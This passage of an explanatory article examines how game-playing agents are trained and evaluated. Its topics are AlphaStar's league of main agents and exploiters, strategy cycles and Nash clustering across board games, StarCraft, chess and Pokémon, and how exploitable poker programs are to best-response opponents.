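Favouring the hardest opponents pushes the agent to improve its worst result instead of its average. This resembles equilibrium play, which aims to do as well as possible against the most damaging opponent. Favouring hard opponents also ensures that the agent trains against a rare but effective counter-strategy, which it would seldom face if opponents were drawn evenly from hundreds of players.

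Twelve agents learned at the same time, with different opponents and different rules for saving copies:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% all saved players; 15% past main exploiters and older main players they can no longer beat | Current main agents, with earlier versions as practice while they win under 20% | All saved players |
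| When they save a copy | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents over 70% of the time, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every saved player over 70% of the time, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a quarter of copies |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. A main exploiter is trained to find weaknesses in them, and it doesn't matter if other players can easily beat it. League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no saved player can beat. In PSRO, by contrast, each new agent normally has the same task of responding to the mixture calculated from the table.

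### The equilibrium over saved players

Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium of the league at successive points in training. It always put most of its weight on recent players. Player 40, for example, entered the equilibrium when the league saved it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players dominated it completely. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the agents were not cycling or forgetting much.

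At that point the league was saving each main agent about twice a day, so player 40 kept its place through roughly ten newer versions. In AlphaGo's tournament, the strongest version took all the weight as soon as it was in the table. In the league, an older player could stay useful for some days, perhaps because it still beat an opponent that its successors did not. Even so, the pattern is much closer to steady progress than to rock-paper-scissors, where an early player would keep coming back.

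As in any empirical game, adding a strategy that is not in the table could change the equilibrium. If the new strategy beat all the recent players but lost to player 40, player 40 could return to the equilibrium without further training. All the league's agents started from the same imitation of human play, so the table might be missing very different styles of play.

### Three million cycles

The win-rate table contains about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that include at least one exploiter, and about 200 that include only main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted a cycle only if each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. The published picture of the table shows only Protoss against Protoss, but the count must cover all three races. The table has almost 900 players, or about 300 per race, and 300 players can form at most about 1.1 million cycles.

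Most of the players are exploiters, which accounts for part of the difference between the two counts. The published plot numbers each race's main players up to about 80, which suggests some 240 main players in total. On that estimate:

| | Possible trios | Cycles | Share of trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one exploiter | 119 million | 3,000,000 | 1 in 40 |
| Main agents only | 2.3 million | 200 | 1 in 11,000 |

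The raw counts differ by a factor of 15,000, and the shares still differ by a factor of about 290. The way the exploiters trained helps to explain this gap. A main exploiter is trained to beat the main agents, not to defend itself against other exploiters. Saving more main exploiters would add cycles to the table even if StarCraft and the main agents stayed the same. Cycles may also become rarer as players get stronger, so the main agents' greater skill could contribute to their low count.

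Measurement error matters much less here than in the AlphaZero table. The league analysis used about 130 million games, or about 320 per pair of players if spread evenly. Two equal players would almost never produce a 70% result over that many games. But the threshold excludes weaker cycles. Three main agents that each beat the next in a cycle 60% of the time would not count, though all three could belong to the equilibrium. The figure of 200 is therefore good evidence that strong cycles among main agents are rare, but it doesn't show how many weak ones there are.

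### Comparing whole leagues

Relative population performance compares two groups of agents instead of two individuals. Balduzzi and colleagues define it as the expected result when each group plays its equilibrium mixture against the other. If $P$ gives the win rates of the first group against the second, and $x$ and $y$ are the equilibrium mixtures, it equals

$$x^{\top} P\, y$$

On this scale 50% means that the groups are level. Take a league with agents X1 and X2, and another with Y1 and Y2:

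| Win rate of row against column | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| X2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In equilibrium, the first league plays X1 with probability 0.375 and X2 with probability 0.625. It then wins 52.5% of games against either opponent, since $0.375 \times 0.9 + 0.625 \times 0.3$ and $0.375 \times 0.4 + 0.625 \times 0.6$ both equal 0.525. The second league can prevent it from winning more than that by playing Y1 a quarter of the time, so the first league's relative population performance is 52.5%.

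If the second league adds a weak agent, Y3, that loses 95% of its games to both X1 and X2, the first league's plain average win rate rises from 55% to 68%. Its relative population performance stays at 52.5% because Y3 has zero probability in the second league's equilibrium strategy.

A specialist can help its league even if its overall record is poor. Suppose X3 beats Y2 80% of the time but beats Y1 only 10% of the time. Its average is 45%, the same as X2's, yet adding it raises the first league's performance to 56.7%. The new equilibrium uses X1 and X3 because each covers the other's weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding agents to a group can never lower its relative population performance. If strength is transitive, the measure compares only the best agent in each group.

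### Which parts of the league mattered

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's design with shorter training runs on one map, using only Protoss. They began with main agents alone, then added main exploiters and finally league exploiters:

| League | Elo rating of main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
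| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The article does not name the league that each group faced for the percentages in the last column, so these can only be compared with one another. Part of the improvement also comes from how it is measured, since each exploiter joins the league and can be included in its equilibrium mixture. A league could therefore improve on this measure without its main agents getting any better.

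The Elo ratings are therefore more useful evidence about the main agents, and they rise too. Vinyals and colleagues use $e$ instead of 10 in the Elo formula, so the total gain of 284 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 67%, compared with 84% under the chess formula. But the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, which may favour a main agent that has practised against similar players.

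Another test compared ways of choosing opponents, with main agents only. It measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

| Training method | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play, half each | 1,540 | 71% |

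Self-play and the half-and-half method are only 21 rating points apart, so matches between them should be nearly even. The ratings alone don't show how differently the two agents performed against their own earlier versions. At a typical point in training, the self-play agent lost slightly more often than it won against at least one earlier version, while the half-and-half agent beat every earlier version at least 71% of the time.

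Fictitious self-play, by contrast, kept its advantage over past versions but improved slowly, probably because it played so many games against easy opponents. Combining self-play with difficult past opponents gave the highest rating and the least forgetting. These results come from short runs with one race, so the differences might not be the same over 44 days of training with all three races.

### The January 2019 matches

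Before the 44-day league, DeepMind had chosen agents for matches against professionals by drawing them from an equilibrium, without choosing the same one twice. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes the earlier league, which trained for 14 days, only with Protoss and on a single map. As in the later league, the equilibrium gave the newest players the most weight.

In December 2018, AlphaStar won 5–0 against the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss. After another week of training, it also won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest Protoss players. AlphaStar could see all visible parts of the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) also found that AlphaStar acted faster and more accurately in combat than the professionals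 whose games it examined.

Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, notes that a longer series against a single agent would test whether a professional could learn to exploit it. A player who faces a new agent each game has little chance to learn its weaknesses. A single agent also lacks the mixture's guarantee against losing.

Choosing agents without replacement slightly weakens even the mixture's guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, once rock and paper have been used, an opponent who knows the rule can be sure scissors is next. This could hardly have helped MaNa, who did not know which agents were in the mixture, but it would help an opponent who had studied the league.

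MaNa then beat a prototype that had to use a camera. Irpan reports that the prototype could not deal with units dropped into its base from the air and wasted time moving its army back and forth. DeepMind rated its camera version above 7,000 on an internal leaderboard, almost level with the version that saw the whole map. Ratings from games against other agents therefore did little to reveal a weakness that a person could use.

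Korzekwa gives three possible reasons for the loss: the difficulty of using the camera, too little training, and flaws that the earlier agents may have shared. The prototype had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that played TLO. Those agents lost 94% of their games to the ones that later beat MaNa, so another week could have made a large difference. But MaNa never used the same attack against the stronger agents, so nobody knows whether they would have defended better.

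### Opponents from outside the league

To evaluate the main agents in the 44-day league, DeepMind used 17 validation agents that the main agents did not meet in training. Each was trained to follow a hand-picked human strategy, such as building aircraft early. The share of these strategies that the main agents could beat in more than half of 160 games rose steadily. A caption in the article mistakenly describes this measure as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents, but the plot's axis and the main text both show that the main agents improved.

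Vinyals and colleagues also take the main exploiters' declining performance as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit. The decline could partly be due to the exploiters having too little time. A main exploiter starts again from the imitation network after at most 4 billion steps, about a day of training, while a main agent keeps learning for all 44 days. Huang, Wu and colleagues built their own version of the league for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) and found that its exploiters became less able to find weaknesses as training went on. They suggest that a strong target makes it harder to search the whole range of strategies from the same starting point.

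Human players provided a test further from the league's own methods. The final agents played 30 anonymous games with each race on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with a camera and limits on how fast they could act:

| Race | Games won out of 30 | Rating on Battle.net |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest rank, and above 99.8% of ranked players. AlphaStar had not trained against these opponents, so the ratings are strong evidence that it could handle a wide range of human strategies. They are more informative than the number of wins because the service chose opponents of similar skill.

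Vinyals and colleagues state that these games do not directly measure how easily players could exploit AlphaStar if they met it repeatedly. DeepMind used several accounts in the final test, partly to keep players from recognising it. An earlier test had ended early when AlphaStar's anonymity was compromised after 50 games. MaNa praised the final version but said he could still spot some weaknesses.

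Among the games that DeepMind released, Huang and colleagues found some in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers beside the opponent's base at the start of the game. The researchers attribute these losses partly to poor scouting, which left AlphaStar unaware of what was coming. The released games include some played by earlier, weaker versions of AlphaStar, so the final version may not account for all of these losses.

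The cannon rush was popular early in DeepMind's January league but disappeared as stronger strategies emerged. It was also one of the strategies that the later validation agents used. A strategy can therefore disappear from a league and still work for a human player, either because the person carries it out better than the agents did or because the agents gradually stop preparing for it.

### Later StarCraft II agents

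Few groups could repeat the experiment at DeepMind's scale, since each of the 12 learning agents used 32 specialised processors for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt with one main agent and four exploiters, which generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30 of its speed.

Huang and colleagues later trained ROA-Star, which gives exploiters more specific tasks. Some refine the main agent's most successful strategies to look for small errors in how it fights. Others follow strategies that the main agent has not learned to carry out well, which may reveal gaps in its wider planning. ROA-Star also learns to predict what the opponent is hiding and gets a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

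Its developers tested it in repeated games against four professional Protoss players, which is closer to the test that Irpan wanted:

| Opponent | Rank among Protoss professionals | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star won 35 of the 65 games, or 54%. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 66%, so the result is consistent with the agent being as strong as these professionals. Three of them each had 20 games to look for weaknesses, and none finished ahead. The totals alone cannot show whether the players did better in their later games, which would suggest that they were learning to exploit the agent.

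## How cycles vary with skill across board games and StarCraft

In AlphaStar's league, strong cycles were common when exploiters took part and rare among the main agents alone. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people play for enjoyment have the most cycles among strategies of middling skill, and few among the weakest and the strongest. A plot of such a game, with skill as height and the number of cycles at each skill level as width, would look like a spinning top.

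Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games hold people's interest when players can improve with practice, which requires some order of strength, and can choose among several styles, each good against some styles and bad against others. They argue that style matters less as players improve, so cycles become less common at high skill. Cycles are also less common at the lowest skill levels, because few strategies lose to everybody. If this is right, a training system that starts from weak agents needs many different opponents to avoid cycling through strategies without improving, while one that starts from skilled human play, as AlphaStar's did, needs fewer.

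### Long cycles through signalling

Czarnecki and colleagues prove one part of the picture, which is that very long cycles exist in almost any game with enough moves. The proof uses strategies that no person would play:

1. Number the strategies and write down any table of wins and losses for them.
2. Each strategy uses its opening moves to spell out its own number in binary, while its opponent does the same.
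3. Both look up in the table which of them should win.
4. They play the rest of the game to produce that result, and the loser throws the game if necessary.

This works if either player can still win after the signalling. If each player can send $n$ bits by then, each can signal one of $2^n$ (rounded down) different numbers, and for every win–loss table of that size, some set of the game's strategies produces it.

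Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits. Since $2^{5.58}$ is about 47.8, for any 47 by 47 payoff table, some set of 47 tic-tac-toe strategies produces it. Rock-paper-scissors allows no bits because the first move ends the game.

In Go, each player can fill one half of the board, 180 points, and leave the centre empty. The order in which a player fills these points can encode a message to the opponent. There are $180!$ possible orders, or about 1,094 bits, which Czarnecki and colleagues round down to 1,000. Black then either resigns or plays in the centre and wins. Because the players can exchange this much information before the outcome is decided, Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In a video game such as StarCraft or Quake, two players can meet and make 60 tiny movements a second, each carrying one bit, which gives 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

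These numbers are impressive, but we can infer almost nothing about the shape from them. The theorem covers every table, including perfectly ordered ones, so the same argument gives $2^{1000}$ Go strategies in a strict order of strength. In the proof's cycle, each strategy beats all those with lower numbers, except that the first beats the last, so even the cycle is nearly an order. The proof also doesn't show how skilled these strategies are. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the middle because the strategies try neither to win nor to lose, which is plausible but not part of the theorem.

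An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) raised a similar objection, writing that almost any game with several moves would have such cycles, even one with random payoffs. In a reply published with the review, Czarnecki and colleagues agreed that long cycles are only one property of the spinning-top shape. They call the shape a hypothesis because they could not prove its other properties.

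One of their calculations does connect cycles with skill. They repeated the tic-tac-toe analysis for players that search a fixed number of moves ahead, and the guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as the search got deeper, because a player that can already find a win has no freedom left for signalling. The guarantee is only a minimum, so longer cycles could exist at any depth.

### Nash clustering

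Looking for the shape in a table of results requires a measure of skill and a measure of how cyclic the agents at each level are. Few tables divide into layers in which every agent beats every agent in the layers below, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clustering. They find the table's equilibrium, group the agents in its support into a cluster, remove them, and repeat until no agents are left. If a table has several equilibria, they use the most evenly spread one, as in Nash averaging.

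In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained six agents to play competitive Pokémon, a two-player game in which each side commands a team of creatures. S learned by self-play, F by fictitious play and D by double oracle, all starting from random network weights. S+, F+ and D+ used the same methods but started from a network that imitates human players. Each pair played 100 games with a single team, and the table shows how many the row agent won.

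| | S | F | D | S+ | F+ | D+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | – | 30 | 95 | 20 | 61 | 62 |
| F | 70 | – | 38 | 63 | 83 | 78 |
| D | 5 | 62 | – | 40 | 17 | 8 |
| S+ | 80 | 37 | 60 | – | 38 | 55 |
| F+ | 39 | 17 | 83 | 62 | – | 89 |
| D+ | 38 | 22 | 92 | 45 | 11 | – |

The clusters follow from these results by hand calculation:

1. F beats S, S beats D and D beats F. By the three-agent rule, the equilibrium of this cycle is 0.58 for F, 0.26 for D and 0.16 for S. Against that mixture S+ wins 49.7% of games, D+ 42.7% and F+ 37.6%. None of them beats it, so it is the equilibrium of the whole table, and F, D and S form the first cluster.
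2. Among the remaining three, F+ beats both of the others and forms the second cluster alone.
3. S+ beats D+, so S+ is the third cluster and D+ the fourth.

A cluster's position in this sequence measures its skill, and its size measures how cyclic the game is at that skill level. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that an earlier cluster at least breaks even against any later one in relative population performance. This is because the later clusters' agents were still in the table when the earlier cluster was found, and no agent in the table can beat the equilibrium mixture on average.

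The guarantee applies to the group, not to each member. D is in the first cluster only because it beats F. It is beaten by S+, F+ and D+, losing to D+ by 92 games to 8.

Cluster sizes are also very sensitive to small errors. If S+ had won 38 games against F instead of 37, it would have beaten the first mixture. The new equilibrium would have included every agent except F+, and the cluster sizes would have changed from 3, 1, 1 and 1 to 5 and 1.

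Adding agents changes the clusters too. Angliss and colleagues also tested five simpler agents, including one that scores its moves by hand-written rules. This rule-based agent beats D in all 100 games and would win 57% of games against the first mixture. With all eleven agents included, the first cluster contains F, D and the rule-based agent, and S drops to the second cluster with S+ and F+.

### The nine-game experiment

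Czarnecki and colleagues applied Nash clustering to nine games. One was StarCraft II, for which they used the table from AlphaStar's league. The other eight were small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Even tic-tac-toe has about $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, so they had to take a sample. For each board game they created 2,000 search programs:

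| Type of program | Number |
|---|---|
| Searches up to nine moves ahead for a win | 950 |
| Searches up to nine moves ahead for a loss | 900 |
| Tree search with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games per move | 150 |

Search depth controls a program's skill. Each setting had 50 versions with different random numbers, which made them choose differently where the search found no answer. Every pair of programs played twice, and each moved first once. After the researchers removed programs with identical results, about 1,000 remained per game.

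All nine games showed the expected shape, with the largest clusters at intermediate skill levels. On the 3×3 Go board, the top clusters still contained more than one program, which Czarnecki and colleagues attribute to the board's symmetries.

Two games from the research literature looked different. In Colonel Blotto with 10 troops and five battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top. Rearranging the same numbers of troops among the battlefields gives an equally good strategy, and the best players have to mix over all the arrangements to stay unpredictable. In the disc game, each agent is a random point in a circle and the payoff is only the cyclic term of multidimensional Elo, $a_i b_j - b_i a_j$. This game has no order of strength, so its cycles cannot shrink as skill increases.

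The researchers also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of the weakest programs in the table and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Choosing the weakest kept the process from jumping straight to the best program.

The Pokémon table shows why population size matters. A population of one that starts with D moves to D+, then to S, and then cycles forever from S to S+ to F+ and back to S. It never finds F, which has the highest average win rate of the six agents. A population of two that starts with D and D+ passes through S, S+ and F+, reaches F and stops, because no other agent beats F and F+ on average.

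In the nine games, small populations cycled, while populations above a certain size almost always reached the best program. A single agent was enough to do so in a game built from Elo ratings, but no population size was enough in the disc game. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Czarnecki and colleagues add that the required populations are much larger than those used in practice. However, the process chose ready-made programs from a table, and a neural network in training might not find the same replacements.

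### Effects of sampling

Some of the narrowing at the ends comes from how researchers measure cycles. Besides measuring cluster sizes, they count the three-agent cycles that include each agent. Each cycle needs one opponent that the agent beats and one that beats it, so an agent that beats $w$ opponents and loses to $l$ can be in at most $w \times l$ cycles. Among 1,000 agents, this limit is 249,500 for an agent that beats 500 of the others, 46,550 for one that beats 950, and zero for one that beats them all. A plot of cycles against the share of opponents beaten must therefore taper at both ends in any game.

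The same reviewer asked whether a table of random match results would give the bell-shaped curve. It largely would for counts of cycles. Cluster sizes are better evidence, because if coin tosses decided every match, the first equilibrium would include about half of all agents on average and the widest cluster would be at the top.

Cluster sizes can still reflect how many agents the researchers sampled at each level. Ten agents of similar skill form 120 trios and twenty form 1,140, so doubling the sample at one level gives far more chances for a cycle. The supplement to the paper contains a model that shows this. It gives each agent a random strength $S_i$ and each pairing a random deviation $W_{ij}$, with payoff

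$$S_i - S_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{ij} - W_{ji})$$

The deviations are as large among strong agents as among average ones, but the model still produces a spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that most of the strengths are near the average, so cycles are more likely there.

The choice of board-game programs also matters. Nearly half of them were trying to lose, which helps create the lower tip. Another reviewer doubted the value of including them, since nobody would build such an agent. At the upper end, a nine-move search covers a whole game of tic-tac-toe, so the random numbers stop making a difference and the researchers remove the duplicates. This fits the idea that near-perfect players resemble one another. But full-sized Go is far from solved, and the strongest known programs may still be well below the upper tip. A later section describes a more direct test of this, using opponents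 trained to defeat those programs.

StarCraft II is the only one of the nine games whose agents came from deep reinforcement learning. According to the supplement, the sample is heavily skewed because each new player in AlphaStar's league had trained to beat the earlier ones. The first players never learned to defend themselves against their successors, so they look as if they were designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues would expect only the upper cone if the sample of weak players were more even. They describe the result as a study of AlphaStar's agents, which may not reflect StarCraft II itself.

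Bertrand and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, later reanalyzed the same tables. They split a table of log-odds into a sum of components called disc games, with adjustable coordinates, each either completely ordered or completely cyclic. They prove that at most one component can be ordered, and they classify the whole table by its largest component. That component is ordered for Go and AlphaStar, and cyclic for Blotto and a simplified form of poker. This supports the claim that strength in Go and StarCraft mostly follows an order, but it does not show how cycles vary with skill. A mostly ordered table can still contain the millions of cycles found in AlphaStar's league.

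Similarity offers another explanation for a narrow top. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, show that groups of similar competitors approach a perfect order if payoffs change smoothly with their traits. A short expansion gives the intuition. Let $x$ and $y$ be the traits of two competitors, measured from the group's average. Then the payoff of the first against the second is approximately

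$$g \cdot (x - y) + q(x) - q(y) + x^{\top} C y$$

Here $g$ is the direction of improvement and $q$ is a quadratic function. The first three terms amount to giving each competitor a rating, and only the last can create cycles. If the differences within the group shrink to a tenth of their size, the leading term shrinks to a tenth but the cyclic term shrinks to a hundredth. The argument fails if $g$ is zero, because then no direction is an improvement and the cyclic term can be as large as the other terms.

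AlphaStar's main agents may form few strong cycles because they are alike, since they all descend from networks that imitate human play. Cebra and Strang also point to work that found cycles in Go by training agents to be both strong and different from one another.

### Human chess, Xiangqi and StarCraft players

Human players are a useful check because nobody selected them to fill a range of skill. For *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected more than a billion games from two online chess sites and took a sample from each month. They divided the ratings into bands and treated each band as a single player. Cluster size and the number of cycles both peaked at ratings between 1,300 and 1,700, in every year from 2013 to 2020 on one site and in 2019 on the other.

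Most players also have ratings in that range. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the cycles may keep people there, because improving requires learning to counter many styles at once. The overlap could also come from the method. When two rating bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions cannot form a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at the lowest and highest ratings, which have few players, so filling them this way tends to remove cycles where the hypothesis predicts few.

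Treating a band as a player also averages out the individual styles that the hypothesis is about. Neighbouring bands are hard to tell apart. With a gap of ten rating points, the stronger band should score about 51.4%, and without draws that lead would take nearly 5,000 games to reach two standard errors. So some of the cycles may be false, like the false cycles that arise among AlphaZero's checkpoints.

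Data are much scarcer for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games and again found the largest clusters at middling ratings. Even 50 rating bands would give 1,225 pairings, with an average of about eight games each. The paper also used Elo predictions to fill the gaps, so its result adds little to the one for chess.

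Their evidence from self-play is more relevant to deep reinforcement learning. They trained an AlphaZero-style program and found three checkpoints that formed a cycle, each beating the next, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pairing. The cycle may not be real, because with 100 games the 95% confidence interval for the 54% win rate runs from 44% to 63%.

Li and colleagues then built JiangJun, which chooses its training opponents from an equilibrium over saved agents. It beat the AlphaZero-style program in more than 85% of games and won 99.41% of its games against people on the messaging app WeChat. To compare how exploitable the two programs were, the researchers trained an opponent against each. The opponent trained against JiangJun won 8.41% of its games, and the one trained against the other program won 25.53%. A true best response would score at least 50%,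 counting draws as half, because it could copy the agent it faces. If few of the other games were draws, these opponents were too weak to show how exploitable either program is.

Bertrand and colleagues analysed 1.7 million StarCraft II games from human tournaments. The results looked less ordered than those of strong online chess players, even when they kept only pairs with more than 200 games. If cycles diminish toward the highest skill levels in both games, the StarCraft players seem to be further from those levels than the chess players. However, they did not account for which race each player used, and a player who changes race may also change style.

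### Pokémon agents trained on more teams

Angliss and colleagues take their one-team results as evidence that competitive Pokémon is cyclic. They highlight three matches: F beats F+ by 83 games to 17, F+ beats D by 83 to 17, and D beats F by 62 to 38. When they trained new agents with the same methods on more teams, this cycle disappeared:

| Teams in training | F's wins against F+ | F+'s wins against D | D's wins against F |
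|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 83 | 62 |
| 3 | 38 | 82 | 47 |
| 10 | 29 | 81 | 36 |

Of the 20 possible trios of the six agents, five form cycles with one team, none with three teams and one with ten. The ten-team cycle includes results of 51–49 and 52–48, which could easily be due to chance. Four of the five one-team cycles depend on D beating F, and the 95% confidence interval for D's win rate in that matchup is 52% to 71%. If F were actually stronger than D, F would beat all five other agents and form the first cluster alone.

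Cycles declined without the increase in skill that the spinning top would suggest. When Angliss and colleagues compared the highest-rated agent from each setting on a team they had all trained on, the one-team agent won 79% of its games against the three-team agent, 83% against the ten-team agent and 92% against the 30-team agent. A simpler explanation for the decline is that advantages average out across teams. Each game used randomly drawn teams, so an agent that counters another with one team may lose that advantage with the next. Each method also seems to have had only one training run per setting, and another run might give a different pattern.

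The best agents could still be beaten, even though the tables were more orderly. For each of the four settings, Angliss and colleagues trained a new opponent against the highest-rated agent, starting from the network that imitates people. After 3 million training steps, each opponent won about 100% of its games, although for agents that play several teams the benchmark counts only the worst pairing of teams. The one-team agent, F+, had won some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong human players also learned to beat it after enough games in a row.

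## Exploitability of agents for poker and Stratego

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a perfect player would never need to choose moves at random. Poker and Stratego hide the opponent's cards or the identities of their pieces, but players' actions give clues about what they hold. A predictable player reveals too much, so best play usually requires choosing some actions at random. Researchers therefore often score an agent by how much a best response could win from it.

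### A small bluffing game

Suppose a pot holds 2 chips and the bettor is equally likely to have the best hand or the worst one. The bettor can check, which ends the hand, or bet 2 chips. After a bet, the other player, the caller, either matches it or folds and gives up the pot.

If the bettor bets only good hands, the caller can fold every time, and the bettor averages 1 chip. If the bettor bets every hand, the caller can always call. The bettor then wins 4 chips with a good hand and loses 2 with a bad one, again averaging 1. In equilibrium, the bettor bets all the good hands and a random half of the bad ones. A third of the bets are then bluffs, so the caller, who risks 2 chips to win 4, does equally well by calling or folding. The bettor averages 1.5 chips whatever the caller does, and no strategy without random choices guarantees more than 1.

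Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) describes an equivalent game in which the first player writes a move on paper and lays it face down before the second player chooses. The only hidden information is the first player's move.

### NashConv and exact best responses

NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. If $\pi$ is the set of strategies in use, $u_i$ the payoff of player $i$ and $b_i$ that player's best response to the others, then

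$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[u_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ means the strategies of everyone except player $i$. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is usually half of this total, which is what a best response wins on average if it plays each side half the time.

In the bluffing game, if the bettor never bluffs and the caller always calls, the bettor averages 2 chips and cannot do better against this caller. The caller could hold the bettor to 1 chip by folding, a gain of 1. NashConv is therefore 1 and exploitability is 0.5.

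A program can find an exact best response by working through the game tree, which contains every possible deal and sequence of actions:

1. It fixes the opponent's strategy and weights each ending by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices allow it.
2. It groups the positions that the player cannot tell apart. Each group is called an information state.
3. Starting from the end of the game, it adds up the weighted payoffs of each action across the whole group and keeps the action with the highest total.

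For example, a caller facing a bet cannot tell a good hand from a bluff. If the bettor bluffs with three quarters of the bad hands, the bettor bets a good hand with probability 1/2 and bluffs with probability 3/8. Calling is worth $-2 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac38 = 0.5$ chips and folding is worth nothing, so the best response is to call. Choosing separately for each of the bettor's hands would give 1.5 chips, but the caller would need to see the bettor's cards.

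Calculating an agent's exploitability exactly requires covering the whole game tree. For Leduc poker, this takes about 30 microseconds. It is just about feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. If players can bet any amount, the number rises to about $10^{160}$, which makes an exact calculation infeasible.

### Local best response in poker

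For many years, researchers could compare programs for this no-limit form of hold'em only by playing them against one another. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, second-place Slumbot lost to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, by an average of only 0.012 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested Slumbot and the third-placed Act1 with a method they call local best response. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards the program might hold. After every action by the program, it looks up how likely the program would be to act that way with each pair, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the highest estimated value, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. For a raise of $a$ chips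 the estimate is

$$f P + (1-f)\left[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\right]$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ the cost of calling, $f$ the chance that the program folds, and $w$ the chance of winning if it does not.

Lisý and Bowling ran several versions, with different bet sizes and with betting allowed either in all four rounds or only in the last two. They also tested a program that distinguishes every hand, whereas most competition programs save memory by treating similar hands as identical. The table gives the average winnings of local best response in big blinds per hand:

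| Actions allowed | Rounds with betting | Slumbot | Act1 | Program that distinguishes every hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Also bet the pot or all chips | Last two | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes | All four | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Slumbot and Act1 each lose more than four times that amount to their strongest tested opponent, although both did well in the competition. Baby Tartanian8's developers could not take part in time, so its exploitability was not measured.

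Most of the loss seems to come from treating similar hands as identical. These programs almost always prepare for pot-sized and all-in bets, yet an opponent who uses only those bet sizes can win about 4 big blinds per hand from Slumbot. The program that distinguishes every hand beats the same attack, but it prepares for very few bet sizes and loses heavily to unusual ones.

Every positive figure in the table is a lower bound on exploitability, because local best response is a legal strategy and cannot win more on average than a true best response. But the size of the bound depends heavily on which bets the search considers. Act1 looks about three times as exploitable as Slumbot when local best response can use 56 bet sizes in all four rounds, but Slumbot looks slightly more exploitable when it can bet only in the last two. Local best response tends to bet too early, so the opponent folds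 before the pot has grown, and restricting its bets to later rounds often makes it win more.

Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable of the competition programs they tested. Their highest lower bound on its exploitability is 3.30, compared with 4.02 for Slumbot. A better search might raise either bound, so these figures do not show which of the two is less exploitable.

A negative result is even less informative. Local best response limited to pot-sized and all-in bets loses 0.54 big blinds per hand to the program that distinguishes every hand, but an exact best response limited to the same bets wins 0.09 big blinds per hand against it.

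### Training an opponent

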